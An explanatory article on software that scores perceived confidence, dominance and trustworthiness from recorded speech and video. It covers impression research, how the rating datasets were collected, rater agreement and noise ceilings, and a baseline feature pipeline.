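# Automated judgement of personality traits such as confidence, dominance and trust from recorded speech and video

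## What does it mean for a machine to judge someone's personality from a recording?

Automated personality judgement uses software to turn a recording of a person into numerical scores for traits such as confidence, dominance or trustworthiness. The software works from the picture, the sound of the voice, the words, or some mix of these. Researchers call the field personality computing and have proposed using it in tutoring software, recommendation systems, human resource management and job interviews.

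Some systems predict a person's own answers to a personality questionnaire, and others predict the impression the person makes on observers. *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (2022) makes this distinction and calls the questionnaire answers the person's "true" traits. That term is generous, since the answers are also opinions, formed by the person about themselves.

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a team leader. She sits down at her laptop and records a 30-second answer to the question of why she wants the post. The software returns 0.71 for confidence, 0.44 for dominance and 0.63 for trustworthiness, on a scale from 0 to 1. An employer looking at the 0.71 might want to know any of these things:

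- Did people who watched the clip find her confident?
- Does she describe herself as a confident person?
- Will she do the job well?

Strangers' impressions of her, her view of herself and her performance at work can easily differ. She may have rehearsed her lines twenty times, so that strangers find her assured while she would tick "often unsure of myself" on a form. Her manager may or may not rate her highly a year later. Checking the score against viewers' impressions requires ratings from strangers, checking it against her self-image requires a questionnaire, and checking it against her work requires performance records. If engineers trained the software on strangers' ratings, her score of 0.71 estimates what strangers would think of her, whatever the label on the screen.

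### Traits, states and personality models

Çeliktutan and Gunes, in *Automatic Prediction of Impressions in Time and across Varying Context*, define a trait as a pattern of behaviour, thought and emotion that stays fairly stable over time and across situations. They define a state as how a person departs from her usual way of acting at a given moment, and add that people vary a good deal over short periods. The applicant's nerves on the day are a state. Her clip shows half a minute of behaviour in one unusual situation, so her traits can only be inferred from it.

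A perceived trait (or apparent trait) is one that observers attribute to a person after watching or hearing them. A self-reported trait is the person's score on a questionnaire about themselves.

The standard list of traits is the Big Five. Çeliktutan and Gunes describe them as extraversion (assertive, outgoing, energetic), agreeableness (cooperative, compliant, trustworthy), conscientiousness (organised, reliable, self-disciplined), neuroticism (prone to anxiety, depression or anger) and openness (drawn to new ideas and experience). HEXACO, an alternative model, has a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. Neither model has a trait called confidence or dominance. In the Big Five, both are closest to the assertive side of extraversion, but an extraversion score also reflects how sociable and lively someone is.

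Some researchers instead use two broader dimensions, agency (getting things done) and communion (getting on with others). *The MuSe 2024 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge* (2024), a public competition, had machine-learning teams predict sixteen perceived traits from clips of American chief executives presenting their companies to investors. Eight traits fell under agency, including confidence, dominance, assertiveness and arrogance, and eight under communion, including warmth, kindness, likability and sincerity. The organisers took the labels from a scale of sex-role stereotypes, and people traditionally associate agency with men and communion with women.

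### Correlation, reliability and validity

Nearly all the evidence in this field consists of correlations. To compute Pearson's correlation (r) between the software's scores and viewers' ratings for a hundred applicants, researchers convert each number into a standard score (how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average of its set), multiply each applicant's two standard scores together, and average the hundred products. The result is 1 if the ratings rise in a straight line as the scores rise, -1 if they fall in a straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Correlation ignores the overall level, so software that scores every applicant 0.2 too low can still reach r = 1.

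Rater reliability is how far the average rating would stay the same if other raters of the same kind had done the work. It depends heavily on their number. If $r_1$ is the typical correlation between one rater and another, the average of $n$ raters has a reliability of

$$R_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1+(n-1)\,r_1}$$

In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) had nine students rate silent clips of 13 university teachers. A single student's ratings had a reliability of .25 for "dominant", but the average of all nine reached .75. The figures were .42 and .87 for "confident" and .15 and .60 for "honest". So two people may often disagree about an applicant even when a panel's average rating is reliable.

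Construct validity is evidence that a score measures the trait it is named after. Criterion validity is how well the score predicts an outcome such as job performance. A score can have either without the other; for example, a "confidence" score might predict job performance without measuring confidence.

### What "confident", "dominant" and "trust" can mean

"Confident" may describe what an applicant is like in general or how she behaved on one occasion. A viewer who ticks "confident" after 30 seconds is usually describing how the applicant came across, but people then treat the rating as a statement about her character without having decided to.

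"Dominant" also has two meanings. In personality research it describes someone who takes charge of other people. Emotion researchers use dominance as one of three dimensions for describing a feeling: valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal (calm or excited) and dominance (in control or overwhelmed). A speaker describing a mountain rescue she carried out alone could score high on emotional dominance without dominating anyone. One system can involve both meanings. The MuSe organisers, for example, offered entrants sound features from a speech model tuned to recognise emotion, to help predict perceived dominance as a trait.

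"Trust" is the worst of the three words, because it can mean that the applicant

- is trusting, meaning that she readily believes the best of others;
- is trustworthy, meaning that others could safely rely on her;
- is sincere, meaning that she believes what she is saying in the clip.

A score for "trust" could describe how trusting a person is, how trustworthy they are, or how sincere they seem. A gullible person is trusting but may be unreliable, and a good con artist seems sincere without being trustworthy. Big Five questionnaires often include trust as a part of agreeableness, where it means being trusting. Studies of faces and voices mostly ask raters about trustworthiness. *The MuSe 2024 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge* has a label for sincerity but none for trust, and Ambady and Rosenthal asked about honesty. An employer who sees a trust score of 0.63 needs to find out what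 question the raters answered.

### First impressions from thin slices

People who expect 30 seconds of recording to be enough to judge someone's personality usually cite research on what psychologists call thin slices, short excerpts of a person's expressive behaviour. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) pooled 38 results from studies in which strangers saw or heard less than five minutes of someone and rated them. The ratings correlated with some later or independent outcome at an average of r = .39, and individual results ranged from .10 to .87.

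If people are split into top and bottom halves on both the strangers' ratings and the outcome, an r of .39 means that about 70% of those in the top half on ratings are also in the top half on the outcome, compared with about 30% of those in the bottom half on ratings. Guessing would give 50% in both groups. Ratings based on a minute or two of watching are therefore clearly better than guessing, but they still misplace about three people in ten.

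Clips under 30 seconds averaged .33 and clips of four to five minutes averaged .45. The difference is well within chance, but the averages rest on only seven and four results, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from longer clips. A later experiment by Carney and colleagues, described by Çeliktutan and Gunes, compared slices from 5 seconds to 5 minutes. Accuracy rose with length for extraversion and agreeableness and showed no significant trend for the other Big Five traits. It was also lower for slices from the start of a conversation, so judging applicants on their opening answer may be less accurate.

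In the 1992 analysis, "accuracy" meant predicting outcomes such as whether a speaker was lying or how a supervisor rated a therapist. The analysis left out studies that compared impressions with self-reports. If raters' scores for a therapist's warmth predicted the supervisor's opinion, this showed that the scores were useful, but not that the therapist was warm.

In the teacher study, the nine students saw three silent 10-second clips of each teacher. Their ratings of confidence correlated .82 with the evaluations that the teachers' own classes gave at the end of the semester. The correlation was .79 for dominance and a statistically nonsignificant .32 for honesty. Adjusting for the teachers' looks hardly changed the overall result. Ambady and Rosenthal then repeated the procedure with 13 high-school teachers, using the principal's ratings as the outcome. The correlations for confidence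 (.35) and dominance (.27) were not significant, while supportiveness had the highest correlation, at .74.

With only 13 people, a correlation of .35 is, by the usual calculation, compatible with a true value anywhere from about -.25 to .75, so the drop could be noise. It could also mean that different bosses and audiences value different things. The outcomes were also opinions. Students who like a self-assured manner will reward it in their evaluations, and so will strangers watching the tape. Such ratings don't show that confident teachers teach better, or that a confident applicant will lead a team well.

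### Impressions from faces and voices

The impressions people form of strangers have a fairly simple structure. In *The functional basis of face evaluation*, Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) asked 55 people to describe photographs of emotionally neutral faces in their own words, sorted more than 1,100 descriptions into traits, and had 327 people rate the faces on those traits and on dominance. They used principal components analysis to reduce these overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions, and two dimensions accounted for about 82% of the variation. One was valence, or general favourability, which correlated almost perfectly with ratings of trustworthiness. The other was dominance, which correlated with ratings of confidence and aggressiveness.

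Oosterhof and Todorov built a computer model of faces and exaggerated the features behind each judgement. A neutral face began to look angry as they made it less trustworthy, and happy as they made it more trustworthy. It looked more masculine and mature as they made it more dominant. They concluded that people over-apply their ability to read expressions. People recognise real anger well enough, but they also see hostility in a face whose resting shape happens to resemble anger. The resulting judgements are quick and, in Oosterhof and Todorov's words, "not necessarily accurate".

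The two dimensions, valence and dominance, apply reasonably well across world regions, though this depends on the statistical method. *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?* (2021) reports a repeat of the original work with 11,570 people in 41 countries. The original method, which forces the dimensions to be uncorrelated, gave the same overall result across regions, but the results were much less similar when the dimensions were allowed to correlate.

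Ratings of voices follow much the same pattern. In *How Do You Say 'Hello'?*, McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014) cut the word "hello" out of recordings of 64 Scottish speakers reading a passage in a neutral tone. They played these excerpts, each about 0.4 seconds long, to 320 listeners. Each listener rated only one trait, so that their opinion of a speaker's warmth, for example, could not affect their rating of dominance. The reliability of the averaged ratings was .88 for both confidence and dominance, and .93 for trustworthiness. Two dimensions, again valence and dominance, accounted for about 88% of the variation in ratings of men's voices and a similar share for women's.

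"High agreement" in this study means agreement between averaged ratings. Thirty-four listeners rated confidence, and a reliability of .88 for their average implies a correlation of only about .18 between any two listeners. Confidence was also related to other traits differently in voices than in faces. In men's voices it was more closely related to valence than to dominance, so a "hello" that sounded confident mainly sounded likeable. In women's voices it was somewhat more closely related to dominance. A "confidence" score from a face and one from a voice may therefore reflect different mixtures of valence and dominance.

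In *Forming social impressions from voices in native and foreign languages*, Baus, McAleer and colleagues (2019) found that Spanish listeners formed similar impressions from voices saying "hola" and "hello", but the acoustic properties behind those impressions differed between the two languages.

### How people can agree and still be wrong

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model is a diagram that distinguishes agreement from accuracy. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* explains that the left side shows something an observer cannot see directly, such as the applicant's confidence. The middle shows cues the observer can see or hear, such as gaze, loudness, pauses and posture, and the right side shows the observer's judgement. Each cue is only a probable sign of what the observer cannot see.

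Three quantities describe the diagram. The ecological validity of a cue is its correlation with the thing on the left. Cue utilisation is its correlation with the observer's judgement on the right. Achievement is the correlation between the judgement and the truth. If the cues are unrelated to one another, and the observer picks up nothing relevant beyond them, achievement is the sum over all cues of validity times utilisation:

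$$r_a = \sum_i v_i\,u_i$$

Suppose viewers judge the applicant's confidence mostly by how loud she sounds (utilisation .8) and a little by how steadily she looks at the camera (.4). Loudness depends on her microphone, so its validity is 0, while steady gaze has a validity of .3. Achievement is then .8 × 0 + .4 × .3 = .12, which is close to zero. Viewers who all rely on these two cues will still agree closely with one another. Adding more viewers makes the average rating steadier but no more accurate.

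Such mismatches also occur with real cues. Among the high-school teachers in *Half a Minute*, smiling correlated .71 with the raters' overall impression but only .33 with the principal's verdict. Among the university teachers, fidgeting with the hands correlated -.70 with the students' evaluations but only -.39 with the raters' impression. These figures are rough, since each group had 13 teachers, but the raters seem to have relied heavily on smiles and given too little weight to fidgeting.

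Evidence that people can agree on someone's personality without being accurate dates back to the 1930s, when Allport and Cantril ran ten experiments on voice and personality. *Feasibility of Big Data Analytics to Assess Personality Based on Voice Analysis* summarises their results as strong agreement between raters that was not always correct. Todorov, Said and colleagues write in *Understanding evaluation of faces on social dimensions* that people make reliable, automatic inferences about personality from faces "despite little evidence for their accuracy".

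*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) uses the lens model to distinguish automatic personality recognition, which infers people's self-assessments from cues, from automatic personality perception, which infers how others assess them. A perception system learns the right-hand side of the lens, which represents how observers get from cues to judgements. If viewers mistake a good microphone for confidence, the software that best matches their ratings will make the same mistake, and its correlation with those ratings will be higher as a result. *First Impressions* (2018), a survey of systems that work from images, found that this research had paid almost no attention to the observers themselves, so it is unclear whose habits of judgement a given model has copied.

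## Where do the trait labels come from, and do the people who give them agree?

Researchers who train a system on impressions usually pay strangers to watch each clip and give the speaker a numerical rating. In three of the four datasets below, the strangers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay people to do small tasks. The datasets differ in how many people judged each clip, what they judged, and how the researchers handled disagreement between raters.

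### Film reviews with three raters each

The Persuasive Opinion Multimedia corpus (POM) contains 1,000 film reviews from ExpoTV, a website where people posted video reviews of products. *Verbal Behaviors and Persuasiveness in Online Multimedia Content*, by Chatterjee, Park and colleagues, describes how the team chose and rated them. Half are five-star reviews and half are one- or two-star reviews. The videos average about 94 seconds, and each shows one of 372 people facing the camera.

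Three raters scored each speaker's persuasiveness from 1 (very unpersuasive) to 7 (very persuasive), and the team treated the mean as the true score. The raters came from a pool of 50 native English speakers in the United States. Each judged only speakers of their own gender, in the hope of limiting the influence of gender on the scores, but this makes it impossible to tell whether a gap between men's and women's scores comes from the speakers or the raters.

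POM has further labels for confidence, dominance, credibility and being "trusting", among others. Chatterjee and colleagues do not give the wording of these questions, but their scheme was similar to the one Mohammadi, Park and colleagues had used on 86 YouTube film reviews in *Who Is Persuasive?*. In that study, raters watched a review and then answered 20 questions without being able to go back to it. They answered "How confident was the reviewer" on a seven-point scale and rated their agreement with "This person is generally trusting" on a five-point scale. The second item comes from a ten-question version of a Big Five questionnaire.

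If the POM raters saw the same item, their "trusting" label describes how trusting the reviewer seemed, not how trustworthy. A minute and a half of someone talking about a film gives raters very little evidence of how trusting that person is. The earlier questionnaire had no item on dominance.

The only agreement figure that Chatterjee and colleagues report is for persuasiveness. Individual ratings correlated .7, on average, with the mean rating. This looks better than it is, because each rater's own score makes up a third of that mean. If $r_1$ is the typical correlation between two raters, and the raters spread their scores equally widely, then one rater's correlation with the mean of three is

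$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+2r_1}{3}}$$

If three people answered at random ($r_1 = 0$), each person's ratings would still correlate about .58 with the average of the three, because that average includes their own ratings. A correlation of .7 implies an $r_1$ of about .24.

For their experiments, the team then kept only the videos with a mean rating of at least 5.5 or at most 2.5, which left 300 of the 1,000. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes most of the speakers whom raters found average or disagreed about, and a real employer can't do this with applicants.

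### Chief executives pitching to investors

The investor presentations in the MuSe 2024 competition come from the LMU-ELP dataset, which covers 177 executives whose companies were about to list on the stock market. According to *The MuSe 2024 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge*, each recording lasts 30 seconds, and the organisers removed material in which other people's faces appeared. The competition's sixteen attributes come from the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, and raters scored each from 1 to 7. A later paper by Christ, Amiriparian and colleagues (2025), *Automatically Predicting Social Perception From Faces Across 35 Dimensions*, describes 35 rated dimensions, including trustworthiness and competence, so the competition used only some of the raters' scores.

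The organisers report that 4,304 Mechanical Turk workers did the rating. Their description of the dataset does not give the number of raters per clip or any measure of agreement. If every worker rated one clip on every attribute, each executive had about 24 raters. The number would be higher if workers rated several clips, and lower for any one attribute if they split the attributes between them. This gap is frustrating because the quality of the labels depends heavily on the number of raters.

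### YouTube clips compared in pairs

ChaLearn First Impressions is much larger. In *ChaLearn LAP 2016*, Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) downloaded almost 14,000 YouTube videos, mostly of people answering viewers' questions to camera, and cut them into 15-second clips. They removed clips with poor sound, more than one person in the foreground, abrupt cuts or advertising. This left 10,000 clips from 3,060 videos.

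No rater gave anyone a score. Workers saw two clips side by side and chose between the speakers on five pairs of words:

| Big Five trait | What the raters compared |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | friendly or reserved |
| Agreeableness | authentic or self-interested |
| Conscientiousness | organised or sloppy |
| Neuroticism | comfortable or uneasy |
| Openness | imaginative or practical |

None of these labels is confidence, dominance or trust. "Comfortable" is perhaps the nearest to confidence and "authentic" the nearest to sincerity. The pair of adjectives for extraversion leaves out assertiveness. The instructions asked workers to imagine they were human resources specialists screening candidates for interview, although the people in the clips were often talking about things like makeup. Workers also said which of the two people they would rather interview, but the 2016 competition didn't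 use those answers.

The team chose comparisons because some raters are harsher than others. A harsh rater might give two speakers 2 and 3 where a generous one gives 5 and 6, but both would pick the same person as the friendlier. To turn choices into scores, the team fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each clip $i$ a hidden score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(j \text{ beats } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j - s_i)}}$$

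Two clips with equal scores each win half the time. A clip one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and a clip two points ahead about 88%. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the workers' choices most probable. Scores are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects every clip to every other, so the team picked pairs with an algorithm that guarantees this.

Paid workers compared 321,684 pairs of clips, so each clip appeared in about 64 comparisons if each pair was judged once. A comparison gives less information than a rating because it doesn't record the size of the difference. Ponce-López and colleagues give no figure for agreement between workers in their account of the data. Comparing pairs corrects for some workers being harsher than others, but a worker who finds men more "organised" than women will still tend to choose the man.

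### A running rating of trust

Stappen, Tzirakis and colleagues (2020), in *MuSe 2020*, took their data from 291 YouTube videos of car reviews, about 37 hours in total. Most of the reviewers were professionals or semi-professionals, and nearly all the speakers were native English speakers from Britain or the United States. The team had scored candidate videos from 0 (emotionless) to 5 (very emotional) and dropped those below 3.

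At least five annotators continuously rated each recording for trustworthiness, so the label is a curve that can rise or fall within a minute as the reviewer talks. It describes a passing impression, closer to a state than a trait. The team's features come four times a second to match the annotation rate. They left the advertising segments in for this task because promoting a product might change how far viewers trust the speaker. Their description of the data includes no definition of trustworthiness for the annotators and no figure for how well the annotators agreed.

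The team combined the curves with a weighted average called the evaluator weighted estimator, which gives more weight to annotators whose curves follow the group's more closely. If five annotators' curves correlate .6, .6, .5, .2 and .1 with the group average, those correlations add up to 2.0, so the first annotator's curve gets 30% of the weight and the last gets 5%.

### The reliability of one rater and of an average

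Researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation. It splits the variation in a set of ratings into three parts. The first, $\sigma_c^2$, is the real variation between clips, meaning that some speakers come across as more confident than others to raters in general. The second, $\sigma_j^2$, is variation in how generous the raters are. The third, $\sigma_e^2$, is everything else, including mood, carelessness and one rater's particular reaction to one speaker. The reliability of a single rating is the share that belongs to the clips:

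$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_j^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

When $k$ different people rate a clip and the researchers average the ratings, the variation due to raters shrinks by a factor of $k$ and the variation between clips stays the same:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+(\sigma_j^2+\sigma_e^2)/k} = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}_1}{1+(k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

The right-hand side is the Spearman-Brown formula, which also gave the reliability of a panel of nine students in the teacher study. With a single-rater reliability of .20 and five raters, it gives 1.0 / 1.8 = .56.

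Some versions of the intraclass correlation leave out $\sigma_j^2$, the variance that arises because some raters score higher than others overall. They measure only consistency, which is whether raters put the clips in the same order. If one rater gives three clips 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 5, 6 and 7, their consistency is a perfect 1, but their absolute agreement is only .33. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, point out that Cronbach's alpha, which most studies of first impressions report, is the consistency version for an average of all the raters. Alpha is reasonable when every rater scores every clip, because a harsh rater then lowers all the scores equally. But crowd workers score only some of the clips. If a harsh rater scores one applicant and a generous rater scores another, the second can get a higher label just because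 of who rated them, so a consistency figure overstates how reliable crowd labels are.

Kramer and colleagues object to alpha mainly because a large panel can make it high even when any two raters agree little, as with the listeners who rated "hello". The objection is fair when someone cites a high alpha as proof that people see the same thing in a face. But alpha is still the right measure for judging training labels, because it estimates the reliability of the average rating, and the system learns from that average.

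### The noise ceiling

Suppose someone built a perfect model, one that predicted exactly what an unlimited crowd of raters would say on average. It would still not correlate perfectly with the labels, because those come from a handful of people and contain their leftover noise. The highest correlation it could expect is the square root of the labels' reliability:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{ICC}_k}$$

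With five raters and a single-rater reliability of .20, this is $\sqrt{.56}$, or about .75. The ceiling depends heavily on the number of raters and on how well any two of them agree:

| Raters per clip | Reliability of the average, if one rater has .20 | Noise ceiling, if one rater has .20 | Noise ceiling, if one rater has .10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .45 | .32 |
| 3 | .43 | .65 | .50 |
| 5 | .56 | .75 | .60 |
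| 10 | .71 | .85 | .73 |
| 25 | .86 | .93 | .86 |
| 40 | .91 | .95 | .90 |

The POM persuasiveness labels have three raters and an implied single-rater reliability of about .24, which limits a model's correlation with them to a ceiling of about .70. If the LMU-ELP labels really rest on 24 raters per clip, their ceiling is probably above .85, and the same correlation would be a weaker result there than on POM. Dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling estimates how well it would correlate with the average rating from an unlimited number of raters. For example, a correlation of .45 under a ceiling of .75 corresponds to about .60.

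The ceiling is an expected value, so a model can beat it by chance on a small test set. The LMU-ELP test set has 60 executives. On a sample of that size, a model with a true correlation of .75 could easily score between about .61 and .84.

Reliability also depends on who is in the clips. Executives about to take their companies public have probably all practised looking confident. If they differ little in how confident they look, $\sigma_c^2$ is small, and the same raters' scores will be less reliable than they would be for a mixed group of job applicants. An agreement figure from one dataset therefore doesn't carry over to another, even with identical questions and raters.

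### Which traits raters agree on

Raters agree most about things they can see directly. Santavirta et al. (2023) had people rate social features in film clips and found the most consistent ratings for simple features that call for an immediate response. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) analysed about 700,000 ratings of faces and found that judgements of character, such as dominance, and of ambiguous traits, such as creativity, depended more on the rater than judgements of how young or attractive a face looked.

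Hehman and colleagues also found that raters differed less when the faces showed stronger emotion, and more when the pictures were varied and natural instead of tightly controlled. YouTube clips and investor pitches are varied and natural, so raters probably agree less about them than studies of standardised photographs suggest. But video gives raters more information than a photograph does, which might increase agreement.

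Studies differ on which of confidence, dominance and trust raters agree on most. In Ambady and Rosenthal's study, students agreed most on how confident university teachers seemed, less on how dominant and least on how honest. If three students had rated each teacher, as in POM, the noise ceilings would be .83 for confidence, .71 for dominance and .59 for honesty. But in McAleer and colleagues' recordings of "hello", the averaged ratings were slightly more reliable for trustworthiness than for confidence or dominance. Perhaps listeners who hear less than half a second of a voice judge trustworthiness by how pleasant the voice sounds, which is easier to agree on than honesty. A single agreement figure for a dataset, or one for persuasiveness, may therefore not apply to all its traits.

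### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency for one good impression to raise a person's ratings on everything else. A rater who likes an applicant's voice may score her higher on warmth, competence and sincerity, even though the voice isn't evidence for any of them.

Ratings of different traits tend to be correlated. In a study reported in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), people rated written sentences for trust, sociability and competence. The rank correlations were .79 between trust and sociability, .68 between sociability and competence, and .67 between trust and competence. The first is unsurprising, since many psychologists treat trust and sociability as two parts of warmth. The other two are harder to explain because competence is supposed to be a separate dimension. These correlations don't prove a halo effect, though, because trustworthy people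 may really be more competent on average, and many of the sentences were neutral on all three traits.

Having one person rate several traits makes the problem worse. Kramer and colleagues gave each rater a single trait, because judging a face as attractive may influence the rater's next answer. The ChaLearn workers, by contrast, compared the same two people on all five traits in a row. Mohammadi and colleagues' raters answered all 20 questions from memory, without being able to return to the clip, and people are likely to remember a general impression better than details. Their ratings of confidence, passion and entertainment value all correlated with persuasiveness, whether they had watched the review, listened to it or read a transcript. Some of that correlation must be real, since confident people often are persuasive, but the design can't show how much.

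Averaging ratings removes only part of a halo effect. If one rater out of 24 loves the applicant's accent, the other 23 dilute the effect. If nearly all of them find her attractive and rate her as more sincere because of it, the average keeps the error, and the reliability figure goes up because the raters agree. A system trained on such labels can do well on "sincerity" by detecting attractiveness. Researchers can partly check for this by having separate groups rate separate traits. If the correlation between sincerity and attractiveness shrinks when different people rate the two, it came partly from individual raters letting one judgement influence the other. If the correlation remains, it could reflect a halo effect common to most people or a real connection between the traits, and more ratings won't show which.

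### Does averaging remove error or hide disagreement?

Researchers usually justify averaging observers' ratings by the lack of an objective measure. Lin, Girard and colleagues (2020), who studied how emotionally expressive people appear on video, argue that scientists have no agreed way to measure expressiveness objectively, so they rely on observers, measure the observers' subjectivity with reliability statistics and reduce it by combining ratings. This approach treats each rating as a noisy measurement, so the average of several should be more accurate than a single rating.

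Some teams discount raters who disagree with the others. The weighted average in MuSe 2020 gives them less influence. For one part of an earlier competition, Celiktutan, Eyben and colleagues (2014), in *MAPTRAITS 2014*, collected continuous ratings from 21 people on a scale from 0 to 100. They deleted the annotations that were inconsistent with the others and averaged the rest. Discounting raters makes sense if they weren't paying attention. If they were paying attention and saw the person differently, deleting their ratings removes real opinions, and any agreement figure calculated afterwards will be too high.

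Researchers can distinguish a careless rater from one with an unusual view by asking each rater to judge the same people twice, because the careless rater's judgements will be less consistent. Kramer and colleagues did this with photographs of 200 faces and ten raters for each trait. They separated "shared taste", the part of a stable judgement that raters have in common, from "private taste", the part that belongs to one rater. For both dominance and trustworthiness, each accounted for about half of the stable variation in judgements. The raters were nearly all young white women at one British university, and a more mixed group would probably show more private taste, if anything.

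In the reliability formula, $\sigma_e^2$ includes both raters' personal tastes and their carelessness. Suppose half the raters give an applicant 2 for dominance and the other half give her 6, while everyone gives her rival a 4. Both get a label of 4, so a model trained on the averages cannot learn that raters disagree about the applicant but agree that her rival is average. That difference might well matter to an employer. Pairwise comparison has the same weakness. If half the workers always prefer one speaker and half always prefer the other, the model gives the two equal scores, just as it would if every worker had chosen at random. Researchers could keep the spread of ratings as a second label if they have enough raters per clip to estimate it.

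Defenders of these datasets argue that raters' impressions are worth predicting even if they are wrong, because people act on them. Ponce-López and colleagues considered giving speakers personality tests but decided that the results would be "biased and variable". They accept that predicting impressions is a different task from measuring personality, but call it equally useful where people deal with one another, as in job interviews and dating.

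The best evidence for this comes from *Perceptions and Price* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and Miller, 2017), a study of executives much like those in LMU-ELP. The researchers took 30-second clips from investor presentations for 224 American stock market listings and filtered the sound so that viewers couldn't make out the words. At least 40 people rated each executive's competence, trustworthiness and attractiveness, and the researchers averaged the three traits into one score. Companies whose executives scored higher had higher valuations at the proposed price, the final offer price and the end of the first day's trading. The effect was modest. Adding the score to a model of first-day value raised the share of variation explained by 2.3 percentage points.

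It is unclear whether the impressions were correct. The study found no relation between them and the companies' later accounting results. Executives who made a worse impression were more likely to lose their jobs, but the boards that replaced them may just have shared the raters' impression. The researchers advise against drawing a firm conclusion.

A share price pools the opinions of many investors, so the average impression is the right thing to predict when studying share prices. A job applicant usually meets one interviewer or a small panel. If the reliability of a single rater is .20, even a perfect model of average opinion would correlate only .45 with one interviewer's ratings, leaving four-fifths of the variation in those ratings unexplained. An employer might still prefer the average because it is free of one manager's quirks, but this is a good reason only if the crowd judges applicants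 better than the manager does, and measures of agreement between raters cannot establish that.

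## How does a system turn a recording into a trait score?

A model can't learn from ratings until software has turned each recording into numbers. The baseline system for *The MuSe 2024 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge*, which the organisers built as a starting point for the competing teams, does this in steps. For example, the system might be given a 30-second clip of a chief executive pitching to investors and have to predict how dominant he seemed to the raters.

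Engineers call the numbers that describe a recording features. Some are named measurements, such as the pitch of a voice, and others come from inside a neural network. For example, a face-recognition network turns each photograph into a few hundred numbers before it outputs a name. Engineers can reuse this list of numbers, called an embedding, for another purpose. No single number in an embedding means much, but inputs that the network treats as similar get similar embeddings.

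### Features from the face

A program called MTCNN finds and crops the faces in the video frames. The organisers grouped the cropped faces by similarity to isolate the executive's, corrected the groups by hand, and dropped any clip with fewer than five usable face images. Cropping removes the background, but also the executive's hands, posture and clothes. Later steps therefore cannot use cues such as fidgeting hands, which were associated with poor student evaluations in Ambady and Rosenthal's study of teachers.

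Three programs then process each face. The first, Py-Feat, estimates the strength of facial action units, a standard list of visible muscle movements. For example, action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips and action unit 6 raises the cheeks, and together they make a genuine-looking smile.

The second, FaceNet512, produces an embedding of 512 numbers. Its developers trained it to tell people apart, so two photographs of the same person should get nearly the same numbers whatever the person's expression. The embedding therefore mostly describes what someone looks like, and very little of what they do in the clip. Yet FaceNet512 gave the best predictions of dominance among the baseline's six sets of features. This could be luck, since there were only 60 test clips, but it fits Oosterhof and Todorov's finding that people see dominance in faces at rest.

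The third program, ViT-FER, is an image network that its developers tuned on photographs labelled with expressions such as anger, happiness and surprise.

### Features from the voice

The organisers removed background noise with a free online tool and set every file to the same volume. Equalising the volume removes differences between microphones, but it also hides whether one executive spoke more loudly than another. It preserves changes in loudness within a clip.

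They then computed eGeMAPS, a set of acoustic measurements that speech researchers chose by hand. It covers pitch, loudness and voice quality, such as how irregularly the vocal folds vibrate and how breathy the voice sounds. The software takes these measurements over a short window that slides along the clip, producing a table with one row per time step. The table doesn't include the words, so "we doubled our revenue" and "we lost our biggest client" produce similar rows if the speaker uses the same tone for both.

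The system also uses speech embeddings from wav2vec 2.0, a network first trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech to fill in hidden stretches. Another team then tuned it to recognise emotion in podcast recordings. A third set of features, DeepSpectrum, comes from feeding an image of the sound to an image-recognition network.

| Component | Original purpose | What it mostly keeps | What it mostly discards |
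|---|---|---|---|
| Py-Feat | Measuring facial muscle movements | Smiles, frowns, raised brows | Identity and age |
| FaceNet512 | Recognising who someone is | The look of the face | Changes of expression |
| ViT-FER | Naming the expression in a photograph | Apparent emotion | Identity |
| eGeMAPS | Measuring emotion in speech | Pitch, loudness, voice quality | Words |
| wav2vec 2.0, as tuned | Rating the emotion in podcasts | Emotional tone, perhaps some wording | Sounds unrelated to emotion |
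| DeepSpectrum | Classifying photographs | The broad pattern of the sound over time | Words |

None of these components was trained to judge personality. The organisers reused them because they had only 59 training clips, far too few to train a network from scratch to recognise a smile. Using emotion-recognition components makes some sense when the aim is to match observers' impressions, since observers also treat expressions as clues to character. It is harder to justify when the aim is to find out what the executive is like, because the components respond to his mood on the day. The baseline uses no transcript for the sixteen perceived traits, so it does not take his words into account.

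### From a table of numbers to one score

Each set of features is now a table with one row per time step, and the system has to turn it into a single number. It uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that goes through the rows in order and keeps a running summary, $h$. At each step the network computes a proposed new summary, $\tilde h_t$, from the current row and the old summary, and mixes it with the old one:

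$$h_t = (1-z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t$$

The gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the current row and the old summary. If a number in the summary is 0.2 and its proposed value is 0.8, a gate of 0.1 moves it to 0.26 and a gate of 0.9 moves it to 0.74. Training sets the weights that control the gates, so in principle the network can learn to ignore an uninformative moment and respond strongly to a sudden frown.

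After the last row, two ordinary network layers turn the final summary into one score. The summary can reflect the order of events, but anything that didn't fit into it is lost, and the score doesn't show which seconds raised or lowered it.

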